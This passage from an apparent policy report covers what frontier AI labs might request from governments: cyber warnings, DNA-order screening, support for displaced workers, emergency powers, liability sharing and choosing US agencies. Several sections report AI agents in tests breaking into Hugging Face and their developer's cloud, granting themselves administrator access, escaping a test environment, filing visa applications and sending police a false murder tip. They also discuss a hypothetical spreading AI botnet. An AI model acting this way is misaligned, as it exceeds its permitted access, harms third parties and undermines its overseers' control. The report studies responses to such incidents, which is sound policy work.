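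The government gave its warning on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to the new standards. Together with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA's guidance gave practical steps, such as listing every place an organisation uses the older methods and planning for equipment that can't be updated (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

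The warning still caused confusion. It did not identify the weakened methods, and it came two days after Anthropic's papers about the new standards, so readers could easily conclude that both the old and the new cryptography had failed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies clarified on 5 December that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's papers. A lab in this position should ask officials to include such a clarification in the first warning.

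### Attacks in the autumn

Despite the preparations, Britain's NCSC and private security companies were tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks by late November, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

This does not show that Project Glasswing failed, because nobody can count the attacks that its patches prevented. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and does nothing against an attacker who has stolen a password. In May, Anthropic had advised organisations to install patches faster and to require more than a password at login. Restricting one model also gives limited protection, since attackers can use others. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

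### What a lab could ask for

The easiest request is for contact with the operators of critical systems. The meeting with the banks needed no new law, and agencies already deal with power companies, hospitals and water suppliers. A lab could ask these agencies to list the people in each industry who can act on a warning. The list should include people at small organisations, because the heads of five large banks cannot protect thousands of smaller ones. Industry bodies can pass on what the first users learn. In August, for example, the financial sector's information-sharing body, FS-ISAC, offered a webinar on lessons from Project Glasswing.

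A lab could also ask the government for help fixing software flaws. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort called "Operation Patchlight", which would use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code and give the defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and security tools. Government help would be useful partly because a lab that finds a flaw in a component may not know which systems depend on it. An energy department is more likely to know, for example, that half the country's substations do. Public money could also pay maintainers to review the fixes, which would address the bottleneck that Anthropic found.

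Biological threats need different preparations. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence can order pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. A lab can train its model to refuse dangerous questions, but the lab never sees the DNA orders. Fist and colleagues recommend an amendment before Congress that would require suppliers to screen both customers and orders. A legal requirement would be more effective than voluntary screening because a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen properly, although the customer could still find one abroad.

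They admit that experts disagree about whether AI will help novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark. Their best argument for acting now is that attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack physical things such as respirators and vaccine factories, which take years to build. They also propose spending $80 million a year on testing wastewater, travellers and hospital samples for new pathogens. This would help against natural epidemics too, so it is worth asking for even if the fear about AI turns out to be wrong.

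Public warnings are most useful when they give people something to do. In June, an intelligence group told company boards that their defences should work "under pressure", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The advice is good but gives a hospital's technicians much less to work with than the NSA's list of steps did. A lab should therefore give officials enough detail about its model to write such a list.

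### Support for displaced workers

Security measures do not help a translator or junior accountant who loses work to a model that functions as intended. A lab cannot pay unemployment benefits to a whole country, but it can tell officials early which tasks its next model will do well and how customers are using the current one.

Existing American support is poorly suited to workers replaced by AI. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which may not be long enough to train for a new profession. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but this duty does not apply to the lab whose model replaces the workers. The Trade Adjustment Assistance programme gave longer support to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, but Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022.

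A copy of that programme for AI would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. The cause would often be impossible to prove, since a company may automate some tasks, move others abroad and lose customers in the same year. It would be simpler to extend benefits for everyone in an occupation when its unemployment rises sharply. The United States already has a similar programme, which adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high. A lab could ask for this extension well before deployment, because it would cost little if the job losses never came.

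### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 began with an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents used exposed login details to reach outside services, and attacked Hugging Face and one other service to solve their test. They got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

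Both models took part, but the unreleased one was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In a separate test, another internal model gave itself new administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Amodei, linking to a METR investigation, describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

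Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced an intrusion and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, worked out the connection, began to contain the agents, and told the public on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirms that Hugging Face learned only that week who was responsible.

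The two companies took every step in this chronology themselves. OpenAI also reviewed its own conduct, with the help of outside advisers and its safety committee. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal board investigates and publishes what it finds, but no federal body has that duty for AI incidents. The FBI can investigate hacking, but the main federal hacking law punishes people who access computers intentionally, and it probably doesn't cover a company whose models accessed them without being instructed to.

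Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports of such incidents, including those involving models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. But OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, a day before a 72-hour deadline counted from detection would have ended. The main delay was the eight days it took to detect the attack. A duty to report earlier warning signs might have helped more. Axios notes that the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, it had described another model that escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub.

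A government contact could have shortened the delay. If on 16 July Hugging Face had called an official who had a phone number for every frontier lab, the official could have asked each lab that day whether it was running hacking tests and what its agents were doing. OpenAI might then have found the problem up to three days earlier. It might also have found nothing, since it had already overlooked the activity for several days.

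### Help in a worse incident

In July the attack had mostly ended before anyone knew its source, but the delay mattered little because the damage was small. A botnet like the one Amodei fears would leave far less time to respond. If it started with 1,000 hijacked computers and doubled every six hours, it would have 16,000 after one day, 256,000 after two and about four million after three.

A lab would first need a government contact on duty at all hours. American agencies already take reports of cyberattacks at night, but the person who answers must also understand AI agents and be able to reach computing providers and other labs. The lab also needs someone on duty who can switch off a model without waiting for the chief executive. Neither arrangement requires a new law, and the government and the lab can practise together.

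Next, someone has to stop the model. The lab can do this if the model runs on machines the lab controls. If the agents have copied the model elsewhere or opened accounts with other companies, the companies that provide those computers have to stop it. Ordinary hijacked computers probably could not run a frontier model, because it needs many specialised chips. Cutting off the data centres where the model runs might therefore disable the whole botnet, although simpler malicious programs could survive on the hijacked machines.

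Providers can usually suspend a customer under their contracts, but they may hesitate if doing so would interrupt a hospital's services and expose them to a lawsuit. Officials have several powers that might help.

| Existing power | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can restrict foreign access to a model | They do not clearly cover a test that American staff run inside a lab |
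| Warrants to search hijacked computers | The FBI can remotely remove malicious software from private machines | A judge has to approve the search, and the model may still be running |
| Emergency directives | CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair or disconnect systems | They do not bind hospitals, banks or computing providers |
| Grid emergency orders | Once the president declares an emergency, the energy secretary can give grid operators orders for 15 days at a time | They cover only electricity |
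| The Communications Act of 1934 | The president can close communications facilities in war or under threat of war | An accident at an American lab may not qualify, and neither may a data centre |

Officials have already used export controls against an AI company. According to NTD, the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required the company to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models.

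No American law clearly lets an official order every computing provider to cut off a dangerous AI system at once. The government's emergency power over the electric grid is a reasonable model for one, because the president has to declare an emergency and each order expires unless the energy secretary renews it. A similar law for computing could allow orders against particular accounts or copies of a model, so that providers would not have to shut down whole data centres. It could also protect providers that obeyed in good faith and require a court to review each order within days. The lab would have to keep an up-to-date record of where its models were running so that officials would know which providers to contact.

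A government could also misuse such a power to silence a critic's website or punish a lab that had refused a contract, so the trigger should be an active attack or a loss of control rather than a general danger to national security. Britain already has broader emergency powers, which let ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing, but this procedure suits a dispute over a product better than an attack in progress.

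Victims would need help before anyone had settled who should pay for the damage. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the full details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Congress created a federal fund for responding to major cyber incidents in 2021 and gave it $20 million a year for five years, so Delangue's request alone would have used up the full five years of funding. CISA can also send specialists, but a few teams cannot visit thousands of hospitals. A lab could ask the government to decide beforehand which victims get help first and to pay private security firms to be on call.

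Hijacked computers would be in many countries, so foreign governments would have to clean up their own networks. The countries in the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already run 24-hour contact points, though mainly to preserve evidence and help investigators. China is not a party, so the US would have to reach it through the new channel between Washington and Beijing. The lab would have to tell all these governments how to recognise its agents' activity.

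## Sharing liability and financial risk

A botnet like the one Amodei fears could bankrupt the AI developer, and a pandemic that terrorists engineered with a model's help could cost trillions. No company or insurer could cover losses that large, so most of the losses would fall on the victims and on any government that decided to help them.

Japanese law put no limit on the operator's liability for the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, but the claims came to far more than the company could pay. The government had to provide the money and took a majority of the voting shares. The US government would find it just as hard to abandon millions of people after an AI catastrophe, so in effect it already insures the labs against their worst accidents, without charging a premium or setting any conditions.

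### What developers owe now

Tort law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause others, already applies to frontier developers, as an article in Lawfare points out. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main way of governing frontier AI until regulation becomes stronger. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for any injuries it causes. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would apply such a rule to AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Some victims might therefore get nothing, even from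 a rich developer, because they couldn't prove it was careless.

### Four kinds of help

A lab that worries about ruinous claims could ask a government for any of these:

- **A liability cap** sets the most a company has to pay, however much harm it causes.
- **A safe harbour from liability** protects a company that has followed a stated standard.
- **An indemnity** is a government's promise to pay claims against a company. Reinsurance is a similar promise to the company's insurers. The US government has shared insurers' losses from terrorism in this way since 2002.
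- **Direct finance** consists of grants, loans or loan guarantees, for example to build data centres and power stations.

Suppose a negligent developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage. The table shows who would pay.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Government has promised to pay | Nobody has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $20 billion | $0 | $80 billion |
| Cap of $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $95 billion |
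| Full safe harbour, if the developer met the standard | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
| Indemnity for everything above $5 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion | $0 |

A liability cap or safe harbour protects the developer by limiting what victims can recover. An indemnity protects both the developer and the victims, but taxpayers bear the cost. Direct finance doesn't help victims, and the government may also lose its loan if the developer goes bankrupt.

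### The Price-Anderson Act

The best-known American scheme for sharing this kind of risk is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, so it limited what they would owe after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
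|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | The private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to another 5% | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that they owe an equal share for each large reactor. An accident that did $8 billion of damage would cost the insurers $500 million and the owners about $79 million per reactor, however far the reactor was from the accident.

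Insurance for an average nuclear site cost about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover it bought. Premiums are this low partly because the insurers have rarely had to pay claims. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately. The accident cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

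The scheme worked well on that occasion, but it has never had to cover a large accident. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, several times what the American pool could pay. If damages exceeded the pool, American victims would depend on Congress to vote for further compensation.

The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that work at its nuclear sites, and it told Congress that this arrangement was cost-effective and had no adequate alternative (Department of Energy, 2023). A lab that moved its most dangerous work to a national laboratory could ask for similar protection, but this would require a new law because the existing indemnity covers only nuclear accidents.

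### Vaccines and anti-terrorism technology

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers among the things that already have liability waivers in the United States. People injured by a COVID vaccine can generally sue the maker only for wilful misconduct. They can apply to a federal fund instead, but it has compensated very few of them. The older scheme for childhood vaccines is more generous. Its fund is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, and claimants do not have to prove fault.

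A 2002 law caps the liability of companies that make anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security approves a product and decides how much insurance the company must carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, the company owes no more than that amount, and no fund pays for losses above it.

The vaccine fund can be generous because regulators test each vaccine first and serious injuries are rare. A general-purpose AI model can cause harm in far more ways, and one failure could affect millions of people at once. The anti-terrorism law suits a narrower set of AI products. For example, a lab that sells a tool for detecting cyberattacks might already qualify for its protection.

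### What would carry over to AI

Compulsory insurance would be the easiest part of Price-Anderson to copy. It would guarantee some money for victims, and an insurer with $500 million at stake would want to inspect the lab's precautions. Nuclear operators must also carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. Similar insurance for a lab could pay to find and shut down copies of an escaped model.

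The industry pool gives each company a financial reason to care how safe the others are. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants. Labs in a similar pool would have a reason to do the same.

However, the pool would have far fewer members. If six labs had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, and if a botnet caused $300 billion in damage, each would owe $50 billion. They might also be unable to pay, because an AI catastrophe could lead governments to shut down every lab's best products, whereas people keep buying electricity after a nuclear accident.

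Premiums would also be hard to set, because last year's models are a poor guide to next year's risks. It also isn't always clear which company caused the harm. Radiation comes from a particular plant, but an attacker might combine models from three labs with his own software. The victims might be anywhere in the world, and the nuclear treaty that the United States has joined adds only about $57 million in compensation for an American accident.

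The most important difference between nuclear operators and AI labs is regulation. A nuclear operator needs a licence and has inspectors on site, but an AI lab given the same limit on liability today would not have to accept comparable supervision.

### How a cap changes a lab's precautions

The main objection to protecting labs is that protection weakens their motive to be careful. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion is about to deploy a system that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe (both figures are made up). The lab chooses the precautions with the lowest expected cost to itself, which is the price of the precautions plus the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by what the lab would have to pay. It cannot lose more than the $50 billion it is worth.

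| Precautions | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost if the lab could pay all $200 billion | Expected cost if it can lose $50 billion | Expected cost with a $15 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.1 billion | 3% | $6.1 billion | $1.6 billion | **$0.55 billion** |
| Standard | $0.5 billion | 1% | $2.5 billion | **$1 billion** | $0.65 billion |
| Thorough | $1.5 billion | 0.2% | **$1.9 billion** | $1.6 billion | $1.53 billion |

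The lab would choose thorough precautions if it could pay for the whole catastrophe, but it chooses standard ones because bankruptcy already limits what it would pay to $50 billion. A legal cap of $15 billion, roughly the size of the nuclear pool, would make light precautions the cheapest choice for the lab. The cap would save the lab $450 million, but it would triple the chance of a catastrophe and raise the expected cost to everyone, including the lab, from $2.5 billion to $6.1 billion.

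The government could offer the cap only to labs that take thorough precautions, but this lab would refuse. Thorough precautions alone cost $1.5 billion, and the lab expects to lose only $1 billion without the offer, so it would refuse even complete immunity on those terms. It would accept a safe harbour for standard precautions, but it would have taken those anyway, so the victims would give up their claims without gaining any extra precautions.

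A government could instead make the lab buy insurance for the full $200 billion at a price that matched the risk. The premium would be $6 billion with light precautions, $2 billion with standard ones and $0.4 billion with thorough ones, so the lab would choose the thorough ones. No private insurer could sell this much cover, so the government would have to provide most of it. Officials would also need to know what precautions the lab was taking, perhaps from embedded evaluators, and they would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure well.

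A cap would probably change real managers' behaviour less than it does in the example, because they also want to avoid causing a catastrophe, and many have spent years warning of one. But a lab under pressure from competitors will find it easier to skip an expensive precaution if someone else bears most of the risk.

### The case for protection

Liability can discourage a lab from writing down what it knows. A memo warning that a model might help attackers is useful to other labs, but a lawyer could also use it to prove that the company knew about the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many labs are too secretive about their safety measures and testing. Fear of lawsuits is probably one reason among several.

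A government can reduce that fear without excusing the harm. American courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, but an airline still has to pay if other evidence proves its fault. A similar rule could cover the safety findings that labs share with one another or with officials. It would hurt victims much less than a liability cap, although they would sometimes lose their best evidence.

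Liability can also keep a useful product off the market. Suppose a medical model would bring patients $30 billion in benefits, earn its developer $2 billion and lead to $3 billion in claims. The developer would lose money by releasing it, even though patients would be far better off. Hyperdimensional, a technology policy newsletter, warns that tort liability could halt the fast progress software companies have made with little exposure to it. For the medical model, an indemnity would work better than a cap on liability, because harmed patients would still get compensation.

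Hyperdimensional also argues that American law has generally not held providers of basic technologies liable when other people misuse their products. This is a fair argument when a customer uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, but it does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where no customer was involved and the models were under the developer's own control.

### What the labs have asked for

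In early 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would give frontier AI developers a broad liability shield, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). If a frontier model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, its developer would not be liable if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI told Wired that this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

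Under the bill, a developer could have owed nothing if its carelessness injured 5,000 people, even though it could still have had to pay if it injured 50. Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness to establish liability for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

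OpenAI had moved away from this position by June, when it published its blueprint for a federal law. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* summarises the part on accountability as "Liability. No blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrow ones. OpenAI also wants the federal government to concentrate on preventing harm rather than relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

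Amodei took a firmer line in November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with. Amodei wrote that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that regulation should not weaken existing tort law. He would hold a company responsible, in proportion to its fault, when it fails to take reasonable care. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety.

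The example supports him on both points. Even if every court treated standard precautions as negligent, the lab would still choose them, because thorough precautions would cost it more than the risk of losing everything. But under his rule, victims of a disaster that happens despite reasonable care get nothing. The rule also suits a company that spends heavily on safety and expects to be able to prove it.

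The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, would go further. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar the defense that a model had acted on its own. This would help victims who cannot prove negligence, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay them, so the law would need compulsory insurance to do much good in the worst cases.

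Many politicians also want more liability. In September 2025, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose such incidents and help repair any damage (Kahn). A lab that asked Congress for a liability cap now would have very little support.

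Kahn warns that strict liability might discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download, since the developer could not control how people used them. Kahn adds that it might push labs to enter their customers' lines of business, presumably because a lab that has to pay for a customer's mistakes would rather do the work itself.

### Public money for computing and energy

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for the company's data centres. She meant federal loan guarantees, under which lenders accept a lower interest rate because the government repays them if the borrower can't. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) puts the cost of OpenAI's planned expansion at more than $1 trillion. If the company borrowed all of that, each percentage point off the interest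 rate would save it more than $10 billion a year, while taxpayers would carry the risk of a default.

Friar soon withdrew the suggestion and wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reports. Hours later, Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website later that month argued that OpenAI had directly asked the administration for help, and still sought assurances that taxpayers would not have to prop up AI companies.

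A guarantee of this kind protects a lab's lenders but not the people its models might harm. It also helps the lab build more powerful systems sooner, which is the opposite of what it needs if it is struggling to deploy its current ones safely.

Lending money to a lab that has to delay a release is easier to justify. A lab with $100 billion of debt at 6% interest would owe about $1.5 billion in interest during a 90-day delay, and might release a model early to pay it. A short-term government loan could remove that pressure. The lab should have to repay the loan with interest, and the government should offer it only when the law requires the delay or outside evaluators have recommended it. Otherwise a company could get cheap credit by claiming that any late product was delayed for safety.

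## Which agencies to approach, and in what order

No single US agency can give a lab all the help it might need. The NSA, for example, can warn it about foreign hackers but cannot make a rival wait. Congress could do that, but it cannot test a model. A lab has to choose among about a dozen bodies, several of which changed leaders or duties during 2026.

### What makes a good counterpart

A lab can judge an agency by six criteria:

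1. **Legal authority.** It can do what the lab asks without a new law.
2. **Technical staff.** Its people understand frontier models well enough to check the lab's claims.
3. **Ability to handle secrets.** It has cleared staff and secure computers.
4. **Speed.** It can act within weeks.
5. **Protection of disclosures.** Law or contract limits what it may do with what it learns.
6. **Freedom from conflicting aims.** It isn't also investigating the lab, buying from it or competing with it for staff.

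The lab should first rule out every agency that can't do the particular job, and then compare the others. Adding these criteria up into a score would be a mistake, because an agency could score well for answering quickly even if it had no authority to approve, for example, an agreement between competitors.

A lab can easily overlook how well the law protects what it tells an agency. Federal officials commit a crime if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from the public. But neither rule generally stops one agency from passing information to another, which may use it against the lab. A 2002 law gives more protection to information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company volunteers to CISA. Nobody may use that information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The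 law probably covers a flaw in a power company's software but not a forecast about an unreleased model.

### The White House

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His co-leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members.

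The Force is therefore the quickest route to people who can settle a dispute between departments. But it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can influence agencies as long as the president supports it, but it cannot bind a lab by itself. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet factions the Force has to reconcile as "fiercely divided", so a department may still resist even if the Force gives a lab a favourable answer.

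Its plans are also unfinished. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Force and the labs set deadlines for four goals of September's voluntary accord. One goal is for the labs to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

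Clayton may have little time for any one lab, because he is also to serve as interim national cyber director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The director's office has a few dozen staff and lost some of its AI specialists in the spring, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

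The National Security Council, the president's traditional forum for such questions, has been less prominent. Horizon found that the June executive order on AI gave the council no role. Marco Rubio was then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, so a lab that needed diplomatic help could reach both offices through him.

### Commerce and Energy

CAISI, in the Commerce Department, seems the obvious agency to ask for a test, because it has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and has tested models for hacking and biological risks. However, it is small and unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became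 acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would make the move. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. A lab can still learn about its model's flaws privately from CAISI, but a clean result will persuade fewer outsiders if they suspect that politicians influenced it.

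The Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. A lab that tells CAISI its model is dangerous is therefore telling the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Before testing starts, the lab should settle in writing whether the bureau may see the results.

No other agency can replace the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. Their weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024, Anthropic and the department ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The department doesn't regulate AI companies, so it has fewer conflicts of interest than Commerce, although it wants the companies' models for its own research.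 The June order gave the department no part in testing, but a national security memorandum the same month called for it to help provide secure computing sites and a "test range" for AI.

### The security agencies

The NSA is the best first contact for a lab worried about theft because it has some of the government's strongest technical staff and can handle secrets. The June memorandum called for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center can help willing companies with attack exercises, staff vetting, security research and the protection of data centres.

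The NSA also has aims that may conflict with the lab's. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", to which developers may offer the government early access. He bases the decision partly on a classified test of hacking ability that the NSA helps design. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the framework is voluntary, but a lab that shows the NSA its model in order to protect it may supply the evidence that brings the model under the framework. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

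General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director at the time of Horizon's guide, also commanded the military's cyber operations. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, a major buyer of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) shows that officials want the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon may therefore assume that a lab's model is for sale, so the lab should say in its first meeting whether it is asking for protection, offering a product or both.

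CISA, the cyber-defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security, is better placed to reach hospitals, water suppliers and power companies. It coordinates security guidance across 16 critical sectors. But it had lost about a third of its staff in the year before Horizon's guide and was on its third acting director. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of security at the data company Palantir, to lead it. The Treasury may be a quicker route to banks. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, has taken a close interest in AI, and the department leads a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, though in June it was unclear which Treasury office would do the work.

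### Agencies that may investigate the lab

The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, so labs that want to slow down together may need its consent. It is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. On 14 October, it sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

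The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was presenting its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, sees this as apparently confirming the company's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence for disproportionate scrutiny is thin, since OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and people at other AI companies were also told to testify. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

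To get consent for a joint pause, a lab would have to explain why its models are dangerous. The FTC could then investigate whether the lab had told its customers the same thing. Such an investigation would be legitimate, and the public would benefit if it exposed false claims about safety. But the risk of one makes the FTC a poor choice for a frank first conversation.

Going to the White House won't keep a lab's disclosures from the FTC's chair, Ferguson, because he helps to lead the Force. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that on 9 October Anthropic told the Force about its test model's visa applications and other incidents, which it had discovered in late September. The same day, the Force issued a public statement that ordered the disclosure and repair of such incidents and called the use of government systems fraudulent,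 but named no penalty for disobeying.

The FTC sent its document demands five days later. The disclosure may not have caused them, since CBS News reported that the investigation had begun in the summer. Still, a lab should assume that whatever it tells the Force may reach the FTC and the press within days. It will have to report incidents anyway, so it should prepare its public account before calling the Force.

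The Justice Department is a better first contact for permission to coordinate, because it issues the business review letters. But it also contains the FBI and federal prosecutors. The FBI is the right agency to call about an intruder or a suspected spy on the staff, though it may also have to investigate the lab if the lab's AI agents have broken into someone else's network. A lab should therefore keep an antitrust request separate from any incident report, using different lawyers and dealing with different officials.

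### Congress and the State Department

Only Congress can pass a federal law that binds every lab, exempt a coordinated delay from antitrust law or cap liability. It is slow and has few technical staff. Its intelligence committees can receive classified briefings. However, the criminal law against revealing trade secrets covers executive officials but not members of Congress, and the Constitution protects what members say in debate. A lab should therefore give Congress its conclusions but not the technical details behind them.

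A lab could ask Congress to raise CAISI's budget to the level of its British counterpart. This would be cheap, at about $70 million a year on the Associated Press's figures. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. More funding for CAISI is also one of the few requests that would help a lab's competitors as much as the lab itself.

The State Department matters mainly for talks with other countries. The June memorandum gave it one formal task, helping to write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. It has no power over AI companies and little reason to act against one, but it can achieve little with China unless the president wants an agreement.

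### Matching requests to agencies

The choices below assume that each agency's condition stays roughly as it was in early December 2026.

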